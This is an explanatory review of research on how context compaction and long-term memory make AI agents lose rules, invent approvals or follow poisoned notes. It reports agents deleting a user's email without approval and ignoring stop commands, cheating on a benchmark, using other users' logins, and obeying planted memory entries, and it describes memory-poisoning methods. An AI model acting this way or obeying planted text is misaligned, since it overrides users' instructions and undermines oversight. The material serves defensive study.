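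Wang, Wen and colleagues report that 68 of the 95 traces contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents replanned or retried in 34 runs, but none of these attempts fully removed the false information. Typically, they changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. These findings don't contradict the recovery rates in *When to Intervene?*, because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excludes runs that succeeded after recovery.

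Claude also judged which controls could have caught each error. An independent reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have caught it in 74% of runs, and a written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, in 67%. Checking beliefs against the external state before acting could have caught it in 43%. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault was in the plan or the brief and the agent would have repeated it. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In the refund case, the agent could reread the payment record just before it pays. This takes one tool call and would expose the mistake no matter which earlier step introduced it.

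## Rules lost or invented when the context is summarised

A customer's instruction, such as to leave the office chair alone, may exist only in the conversation. If the harness replaces the conversation with a summary that omits the instruction, the agent can't look it up and has no sign that anything is missing. An agent that misreads a payment record, by contrast, can read it again because the record is still in the database. Losing a rule this way is also different from breaking a rule that is still in the agent's context.

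### Why summaries leave out rules

Compaction usually starts when the context reaches 90–95% of the model's token limit, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The model doing the work usually writes the summary, though a cheaper one can do it. Many harnesses also keep the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and some keep the last few messages too. At the next compaction, a model summarises the first summary along with whatever has happened since.

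Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. OpenCode prompts the model to summarise what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. The summary is also supposed to include constraints "that should persist", but the models often left them out.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, while rules are needed only to continue it correctly. The shop's agent can't proceed with the return if the summary omits the water bottle, but it can if the summary omits the condition about the chair, and it then refunds both. A prohibition is also easy to overlook because obeying it means doing nothing, which leaves no trace in the agent's recent work. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the kinds of rules that go missing.

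Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that language models kept a rule more often when it came late in the conversation, close to the request for a summary. Shortening the conversation from 100,000 to 50,000 tokens helped models keep rules from the start and middle, but not those from the end. This supports distance from the request as the cause, which would put rules that users set at the beginning at greater risk of being lost.

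### What agents do after losing a rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless tasks then fill the context, and the final request is for something the rule forbids. The agent has everything it needs to carry out the request and must answer with one tool call. Software checks the call, without running it, for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address.

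Five of the nine tasks involve arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 limit on purchases or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four involve acts that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each of seven models three times on every task under each of seven conditions, which makes 1,323 episodes but only 27 for each model in each condition.

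No model broke the rule while it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. GLM-5.1 stayed at 0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%. DeepSeek broke the rule in 37% of episodes when it had never been given the rule, so Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never giving it. The difference is between 16 and 10 episodes out of 27, so it could be due to chance.

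A language-model judge then checked whether the rule had survived in 405 summaries from five of the models. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it survived, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. Two-thirds of the 405 episodes contained text that Chen had added to push the rule out, so the survival rate doesn't show how often rules survive ordinary compaction. There is stronger evidence that losing a rule leads agents to break it. When Chen edited a summary for GLM-5.1 to omit the rule, violations reached 60%, and restoring the rule brought them back to zero. GLM also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause in that test.

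Chen also had three models continue from one another's summaries, using only the company rules. The table gives the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke the rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Violations depend on both the summariser and the agent, although Chen concludes that only the summariser matters. The summariser's effect is well supported, since GLM's good record disappeared when it received DeepSeek's summaries. But agents given those same summaries also differed, with DeepSeek breaking the rule almost three times as often as Claude. A company that has tested its agent thoroughly could still make it much less reliable by switching to a cheaper model for the summaries.

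The effect also depends on where the rule is stored. In a test with three models, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 points when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. A preserved system message would therefore protect the shop's written returns policy, but not the customer's condition about the chair, which would not be in that message.

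Across the main tests, violations rose by 50 points for company rules but only 6 for acts that models tend to refuse because of their training. The 50-point rise is higher than the overall 30% because it covers only company rules. An agent may therefore pass a safety test by refusing to leak a social security number after compaction, even if it has forgotten every company-specific instruction.

The 30% figure comes from conversations of only a few thousand tokens and summaries that Chen deliberately kept under a tight word limit, so it doesn't estimate the rate in production. In a separate test of different limits, the rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word summary, and the violation rate was 7%. With 15 words, survival fell to 23% and violations rose to 28%. Chen argues that efficiency pushes real deployments towards short summaries, but OpenCode's summary request has no word limit.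 The production rate could also be higher than 30%, because a long run goes through compaction more than once, and in Chen's tests violations climbed from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Long coding jobs and real sessions

Salle and colleagues studied much longer runs. In ProgramBench, one of their three benchmarks, an agent has six hours to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and it must write an original implementation. After a compaction, these rules remain in the agent's context only if its summary repeats them.

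On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. A language model judged the summaries, and a person who labelled 110 of them mostly agreed with it. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a rule as present when the person had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Salle and colleagues attribute the growing loss to repeated summarising, since nothing restores a rule once a summary drops it. That must be part of the explanation, but the mix of models also changes in later compactions. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The two GPT models also compacted more often, about 28 and 15 times per run at the lowest threshold, compared with 5 for Claude. The averages for late compactions therefore come mostly from the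 models that lose the most rules.

Despite these losses, task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's average fell from 15 compactions per run to 2, but its scores stayed about the same. The benchmarks give the agent one fixed goal and let it save its work on disk, so an agent that forgets what it has done can check its files. It can't recover a forgotten ban on internet access this way, but its score mostly doesn't depend on whether it obeyed the ban. The researchers call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly".

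With two runs per task and setting, a small decline could go unnoticed. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, the scores varied too much to support a conclusion. GPT-5.3-Codex's score did fall on PaperBench, where agents replicate research papers, from about 0.60 at the higher thresholds to 0.38 at the lowest. The choice of summariser also affected some models' scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score dropped from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed within the margin of error.

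In these runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, while the anti-cheating rules were still in the context word for word, so compaction can't have started it. The cheating could even cause the rule to be lost, since an agent that is already copying the original program has little reason to repeat the rule against it in the summary. The data don't show whether losing the rule makes an agent more likely to keep cheating.

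Salle and colleagues studied what happens when a person steers the agent, using 44 real coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat. One language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary preserved them. It judged that 19% were lost. With a judge model from a different developer, the figure was 24.5%.

The average combines very different loss rates for different kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a request to add a particular button, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent may change. If a summary leaves out a finished button, the agent can find it in the code, but the code contains no record that the user said not to touch the login page. The study didn't measure whether agents then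 broke the instructions they had lost.

### Why survival is 81% in one study and 17% in another

Wang and colleagues report that only 17% of constraints survive compaction, averaged over methods whose results varied widely. They wrote 15 constraints by hand and inserted each into 50 long conversations in each of three settings: ordinary chat, tool use and web research. Two methods that don't use a model to write a summary, such as keeping only the last five turns, retained almost none of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% of them in its best case and 6.7% in its worst.

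Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which summaries usually keep. Wang and colleagues tested only "side constraints", which govern how the agent works and could be removed without changing its goal. But about 64% of the working instructions and limits in SWE-chat survived, still far above 17%.

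The inserted rules were also easier to lose. In the main tests, each appeared once, at the very start of about 100,000 tokens. In the chat setting, those tokens came from an average of 128 separate conversations joined together, so a rule might be unrelated to most of what followed. When the tool-use conversations were only 10,000 tokens long, survival reached about 90%. But artificial insertion doesn't fully explain the losses. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues in the coding sessions that dealt with those issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

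Differences between the summarising models may explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open models, whereas the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. In ProgramBench, every model received the same summary request, yet based on the losses above, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%, a range that includes both headline figures. Neither study ran its summarisers on the other's conversations, so the size of each effect is unknown. An operator would learn more by inserting a few of its rules into its own past conversations and checking whether the summaries keep them.

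### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

The best-known case of a rule supposedly lost in compaction happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, when it began deleting her email without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that her post about it had close to 10 million views by early March.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote, in an explanation that Willison reproduced, that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

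Yue's screenshot is good evidence that the agent acted without approval. It shows the agent running bulk deletion commands while she tells it to stop. The extent of the damage is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands of messages vanished.

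The evidence for the cause is weaker. The database entry lists a single news report and attributes the compaction explanation to Yue herself. She was well placed to judge, but confirming the cause would require checking whether the summary left out her instruction. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She sent those messages only minutes before running to her computer to stop the agent, so they were probably too recent for a summary to have removed them. The harness may not have passed them to the model until the current run ended. The agent may also have been partly continuing a pattern, since according to Tom's Hardware it was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave the original instruction.

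Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a similar instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to resume but did not authorise any deletion. It then deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the instruction was missing from the summary. The difference is large, although the sessions are not 100 independent tests because they combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the message.

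Yue's explanation is probably right. The experiment makes it plausible but can't show what happened on her computer. It also suggests that a missing instruction may be only part of the cause. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one published example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

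### Approvals and restrictions that nobody gave

Summaries can add rules as well as lose them. In the shop, a summary might state that the customer approved the refund for the chair, or that refunds above $50 need a manager's signature. The agent would read either statement as part of its own notes.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for such additions in simulated office and coding tasks. Each task has a ledger of what the agent may do, and Chu calls a summary's claim about permissions or requirements "unsupported" if the ledger contradicts it. In the main follow-up test, Qwen3-8B added an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of summaries and gpt-oss-20b in 2.4%. They added unsupported approvals in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively.

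These rates are probably too low, because the two instances of Claude that made the final judgements read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Chu checked 60 items by hand and found unsupported claims in 12 that the two instances had not confirmed. Chu's agreement with them was modest (kappa 0.38).

Many false approvals arose when someone approved an action and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Others came from a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as a comment that changes to scheduled jobs don't need approval.

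In the tasks Chu used for development, invented restrictions usually began with the agent speculating that an action might need approval, which the summary then stated as a requirement. Others came from a misunderstood refusal. One agent asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", and the system rejected the request because that wasn't a permitted target. Its summary then included an instruction for the next instance to "obtain explicit approval to publish the release notes", although publishing to the correct target, release-notes, needed no approval.

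Chu tested whether such sentences change behaviour by restoring each task to the moment of compaction and running the agent again with neutral filler in place of the unsupported sentence. Removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled these results after seeing them, and all the improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task. A later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could be chance. Agents that had the full history instead of a summary took unauthorised actions in none of the first 120 runs and 4 of the later 48, so the summary appears to have caused most of the unauthorised actions.

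For restrictions, Chu's pre-planned test found no clear effect from removing the unsupported sentence. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the edited one ($p = 0.58$). A follow-up found a reduction, but it disappeared when Chu left out either of two groups of results. The agent in the release-notes task still lacked the correct target after the edit, which may explain why it kept asking. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summaries, confirmation requests fell to 43 of the 148 runs.

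These models were small and never saw the user's original request again after compaction, which probably gave the summary more influence than it has in most products. Larger models also invent instructions, according to two OpenAI reports that Chu describes. In one, an agent followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In the other, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. All of these summaries came from training, so they don't give a rate for deployed agents.

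### Keeping rules out of the summary's reach

The most direct remedy, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is for the harness to store each rule separately and insert it word for word after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompressed context. Pinning doesn't fully protect against deliberate manipulation, since a message posing as an operator update got some agents to ignore the pinned rule.

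The harness first has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any constraint to a list, which the harness appends to the summary. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the inserted constraints. On a test in which the agent chose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading the messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. This method reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that a tool returned. The harness would also have to remove a constraint once the user withdraws it.

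Simpler measures help less. Marking a rule as "an important constraint" raised its survival from 9% to 22% with one summariser, and repeating it also helped up to a point. Survival in the chat setting stayed below 40% even when the summariser was asked specifically to preserve constraints. Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole conversation to a file that the agent could consult, but this didn't improve task scores. With no sign that a rule is missing, an agent also has no reason to search the file for it.

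To reduce invented restrictions, Chu changed one sentence in the system message. The original, "Some actions need approval", did not specify which ones. Under the replacement, only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. On new tasks, unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new sentence works only if the rules or the request name every required approval. If some approvals are required only by custom, it could stop the agent from asking when it should.

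A false approval is harder to correct than a missing rule, because adding the correct information may not be enough. In a separate test, Chu planted a false approval in otherwise clean summaries, and the agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions to the end of the summary reduced this only to 42 runs, while replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to 1.

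## Long-term memory errors without an attacker

A false line in a summary usually stops mattering when the run ends, but an agent can retrieve a false note from long-term memory months after saving it, in a conversation with a different customer. By then, the exchange that would have exposed the mistake is no longer in the context.

Agents mostly save facts, such as a customer's preferred refund method, and accounts of how they handled earlier tasks. Each record is written, stored, retrieved and used, and any of these steps can go wrong even when everyone involved is honest.

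The agent may record a mistake as a success. For example, if the tool confirmed a refund to the wrong card, the agent might log the refund as successful. A record that was correct when saved can also become outdated. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the agent's note will still give the old limit.

Retrieval usually ranks records by their similarity to the current task, but similar tasks may need different answers. A customer whose bottle arrived cracked shouldn't pay for return postage, yet the search may find the case of a customer who paid because she had changed her mind. The model can also misuse an accurate record, for example by applying one customer's preference for store credit to another.

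Almost all the evidence on these errors comes from experiments that used benchmark tasks, invented users or, in one study, real hospital records that the researcher had altered. None of these experiments measured how often memory causes errors in deployed agents.

### Copying earlier cases

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents a memory of past tasks and their answers. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks in network traffic. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar cases and used them as examples.

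The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the old answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Stronger evidence comes from a test on the driving agent, in which they retrieved the same past cases but replaced the agent's own answers with correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct answers from the start, and when it saved every result, the gap widened as the run went on. Errors therefore spread through the memory, because the agent copies a wrong record, saves its own wrong result, and later copies that too.

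A made-up example shows how far this can go. Suppose the agent gets 5% of tasks wrong when it retrieves a correct record, and a wrong record adds 60 percentage points. It retrieves one record at random for each task and saves every result. If a share $w$ of its records is wrong, it gets $0.05 + 0.6w$ of new tasks wrong. The share stops changing when new records are wrong as often as old ones:

$$w = 0.05 + 0.6w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.6} = 0.125.$$

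Copying has raised the error rate from 5% to 12.5%. If a wrong record added 90 points instead of 60, half the memory would end up wrong. If the figure stayed at 60 points but a check stopped 80% of wrong results from being saved and let every correct one through, wrong records would settle at about 1.2% of the memory. The agent would then get about 5.7% of its tasks wrong.

Xiong and colleagues tested two such checks. The coarse check used a language model to judge each result. The strict check used software to compare each result with the known right answer, to stand in for careful human review. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

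| What happens to new results | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None saved, original examples only | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| All saved | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Saved after a coarse check | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Saved after a coarse check, poor examples deleted later | 32% | 34% | 53% |
| Saved after a strict check | 39% | 51% | 63% |
| Saved after a strict check, poor examples deleted later | 43% | 52% | 68% |

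The agents never did better by saving everything than by saving nothing. The strict check helped all three agents, but a company rarely has the right answer to compare with, and paying people to review every case may cost more than the memory is worth. The coarse check is affordable, but the driving agent performed worse with it than with its original examples.

The deletion rule removed a record once the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With the strict check, the rule improved all three agents, even though most saved records were already correct. A record can be right for its own task and still be a poor example for similar-looking ones, as in the shop's postage case. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. With the coarse check, the rule made two of the agents worse, probably because the judging model's mistakes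 sometimes counted against good records.

### Facts that have changed

Memory systems sometimes keep returning a record after someone withdraws it. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) cites a test by Shen and colleagues in which none of five systems enforced withdrawals in every case. Two of them could return both the old record and its replacement, and ranked the old one first.

Chu's experiments compared repairing an agent's memory with rereading the source. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, read intensive-care records and saved facts and summaries from them. Chu then doubled the strength of one drug in a pharmacy order and asked for the patient's medication list.

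When the saved facts and summaries stayed unchanged, neither model gave the new strength for any patient, and each gave the old one for 8 of 13. Rereading the records produced the new strength for all 13. Repairing the memory produced it for only 8 or 9, whether the harness rebuilt the whole memory or only the affected parts. All 18 of these misses were errors in using the memory rather than in updating it, because the new strength was in the context and the model left it out. In 16 of them, the model had also left out the same drug before the change.

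After rereading, the models omitted other drugs more often. They gave the new strength and kept every other drug for 9 and 10 of the 13 patients, compared with 8 and 7 after partial repair, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up that Chu planned in advance, the models again picked up every change after rereading, but none of the four main tests was statistically significant. Each test included only 8 or 11 patients, so they could have missed a real advantage.

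### Personal preferences in professional tasks

A remembered preference can be true, current and about the right person but irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how such preferences change the arguments of tool calls, an effect they call memory-induced tool-drift. In one of their examples, a user's habit of skimming novels leads the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

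Their benchmark has 105 invented scenarios covering five traits, such as impatience and thrift, in seven professional fields. They ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that showed the trait. The score is the share of important arguments that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, the score was between 0.05 and 0.12 with neutral memories and between 0.38 and 0.83 with memories that showed the trait.

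These are worst-case figures because a language model rewrote each scenario, in up to four attempts, to maximise drift in GPT-5.2. The memories also sometimes shared words with the tool's options, so Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove these matches. The excess over neutral memories fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shared wording therefore explains part of the effect, and how much depends on the model.

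Saving a preference can make the problem worse. Drift also occurred with three widely used memory frameworks, which often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. A remark about novels could become "the user prefers quick checks". In Llama 3.3 70B, such memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. When the researchers shifted the activity back, the model chose the correct argument in 49 of 66 affected calls.

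Dabas and colleagues also scanned the descriptions of 6,062 public tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. They induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. This suggests the weakness isn't limited to invented tools, but the tests used memories written to cause drift and copies of the tool descriptions.

### Experience that makes agents less cautious

An agent's records of successful work can make it more likely to carry out requests it should refuse. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models build up memories from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. With memory fixed during testing, the share of harmful requests carried out rose for every model on all three benchmarks, though sometimes by only about two percentage points.

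As GPT-4o's memory grew, the share of harmful web requests it carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the retrieved records with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the longer context was not the main cause. They argue that the records show how to complete tasks but not when to stop. Retrieving more records at once made GPT-4o less safe, which fits this explanation. A memory full of completed refunds might make the shop's agent too willing to grant them, but the study did not test breaches of a company's rules.

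Adding records of refusals kept GPT-4o safer, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

An earlier paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), also reports that agents became less safe as their memories grew. In one test, safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60, whereas in the tests of Zhao and colleagues it fell early and stayed low. The earlier paper also describes agents that relied on shortcuts associated with past success. For instance, if customers who got refunds gave a shop's agent its best ratings, the agent might start offering refunds that nobody had requested.

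### Notes about another user

When several people share an agent's memory, one person's information can affect another's task. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a mix-up causes harm in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The researchers put 763 of the users' logins in one shared memory. For 85% of the apps that tasks required, the retrieved notes included another user's login, but agents rarely used it. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user.

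The danger was much greater when the user's own login was missing and the only login present was someone else's, worded as the user's own record. When So and colleagues deliberately created this situation, seven models each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. Adding the user's own login next to the wrong one cut misuse from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

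A test that checks only whether the task succeeded can miss this. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of them, it bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card and passed all nine tests.

The study covered logins but not preferences. Models might misapply preferences more easily, because a note such as "prefers store credit" doesn't identify the customer, while a username can reveal that a login belongs to someone else.

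### How the remedies compare

The fix with the strongest evidence is recording whom a memory belongs to. When So and colleagues added the owner's name to otherwise identical notes, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. A name at the start of a login record worked far better than a label at the end, which left Claude Sonnet 5 misusing the login in 28 of 35 runs. With a general instruction to use only the requester's logins, it still misused the login in 25. When the memory contained no errors, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the named notes.

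If the note named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. The harness should take the name from the authenticated session, not from the model. Keeping a separate memory for each user is safer, because the wrong note then never reaches the context. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which separate stores, filtering by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each blocked leaks between users.

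Knowing where a memory came from helps a model less when it has to judge whether the memory is relevant. In the main tests by Dabas and colleagues, every memory described its personal setting, but the models still misapplied them. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories reduced GPT-5.4's score only from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the benchmark, but on 50 harder cases it kept just 61% of the relevant ones. One of those cases includes a note that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which is relevant to meal planning because it implies vegetarianism.

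Expiry dates have the weakest support. In the closest test, Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a given period, which cut the health-record agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. But this rule selects records by how often they are used, so it would keep an outdated returns limit that the shop's agent retrieves every day. A fixed expiry date would eventually remove the old limit, along with many notes that were still true.

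Checking the source before using a fact deals directly with outdated information, and it can take fewer tokens than keeping a memory. On short hospital records, Chu found that partial repair used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding the memory after a change. But even with partial repair, creating and using the memory took 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the records. With records of about 10,000 tokens, the memory took fewer tokens in total than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models' extracts were cut short. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task took the fewest tokens at every record length. The shop's agent can check the returns policy this way, but the only source for a customer's preference may be an old conversation. If so, the agent would have to ask her.

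Deleting a false record may not remove the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. Suppose the agent wrongly records that a customer paid by gift card. It later writes in her profile that she prefers gift cards, and adds her case to a saved procedure for handling refunds. Deleting the original note leaves the profile and the procedure unchanged, and removes the evidence that they were based on a mistake.

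*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for repairing such chains. The system first withdraws everything derived from the bad record, then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid. It restores an item only after validating the item and whatever it depends on. In tests on two benchmarks, exposure to invalid memories was between 70% and 94% in systems without this kind of repair and 0% with it. The method also recovered more than 90% of the valid replacements that a full repair would have produced, at 57% to 76% of the cost. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving suspect records less weight in retrieval, but tests this on memories planted by attackers.

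The 0% figure depends on a complete record of which memories influenced which. A harness can log every note that was in the context when the agent wrote a new one, but the log doesn't show which notes the model relied on. If the harness treats all of them as influences, it will withdraw many sound conclusions along with the bad ones. Some of the withdrawn conclusions will have other support, such as a second order for the same drug, so the harness has to rebuild them instead of deleting them. In Chu's tests on 20 patients, the models still listed a drug with such support in 18 or 19 cases after one of its sources was withdrawn.

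## Long-term memory altered by outside content

A supplier emails the shop to say that broken bottles should now go back to a different warehouse. The agent reads the email and saves the new address as a note. Three weeks later, a customer asks where to send a cracked bottle, and the agent gives her that address. If the email was false, nothing in the later session reveals it, because the email is no longer in the context and the note looks like something the shop itself told the agent.

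When outside content alters long-term memory, the agent has recorded exactly what it read, unlike in accidental memory errors. The text does harm only if the agent saves it, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Retrieval offers little protection because, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, it ranks notes by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted. A planted note can therefore rank as highly as a genuine one.

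### Four ways into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which outside text can reach long-term memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever is relevant, and it decides that the text qualifies.
- The harness compacts a long conversation, and the stored summary includes the text.
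- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that came from outside.

The last channel may be the most harmful, because an agent follows a saved procedure step by step but uses a saved fact only to inform its decisions.

The study also lists nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or track which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't separate trusted from untrusted sources when asking for summaries.

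The other five are in the surrounding software. Typically, nothing checks a note between the decision to save it and the save. Text from all sources shares one context. Outside text uses tokens, so it can influence when compaction happens. New procedures also go unchecked, and an agent that refines its own procedures may treat every error-free run as evidence that a planted step belongs in them.

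### Agents that use memory more freely

To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases in seven kinds of work, such as handling email and files. Each case plants text in something the agent reads and checks whether that text reaches the agent's memory. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, to see whether it follows the planted text. They tested OpenClaw, the agent involved in the inbox deletion, and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, both running on gpt-oss-120b.

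On average, OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases and later followed 17% of what it had saved. Hermes saved 67% and followed 65%. Combining the two rates for the five kinds of attack that both agents faced gives an overall success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 44% against Hermes.

Hermes has looser rules than OpenClaw about what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw loads its notes only if the model calls a search tool. Their saving rates differed most for false information worded as ordinary fact, which OpenClaw saved in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%.

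The study concludes that agents that write and retrieve memory more freely are easier to poison. This is thin evidence for a general rule, because the study compared only two agents, which differ in several ways and ran on the same model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the planted text also arrived in a labelled block instead of through a tool.

An earlier experiment provides better evidence about retrieval. Microsoft's 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes a test email assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could save and search its own notes. The team sent it one email containing a false rule about forwarding messages on internal code to an outside address. It then received 30 ordinary emails, including 10 about code that it was supposed to answer.

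The attack worked in 4 cases out of 10. In the others, the assistant answered without searching its memory. The team then changed the assistant's instructions to encourage it to check its memory before replying, as a developer might do to make it more useful. With the new instructions, it forwarded the emails more than 80% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the model and memory system stayed the same, so the result isolates the effect of using memory better than a comparison of two products does. The assistant also handled unrelated emails correctly, so its operator might not have noticed anything wrong.

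### Fragments and dormant records

Some planted records are harder to recognise than others. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty.

At level 1, a record is harmful by itself, such as a note giving a false address for a company's software server. At level 2, the attacker splits the false information into several records that look harmless and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together. For example, one record might mention that the company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer one's address. At level 3, a record has no effect until an ordinary event makes it relevant. A rule about who receives the month-end report, for example, affects the agent only when it prepares that report.

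The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's later answer matched what the attacker wanted, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Level 1: single record | Level 2: fragments | Level 3: dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
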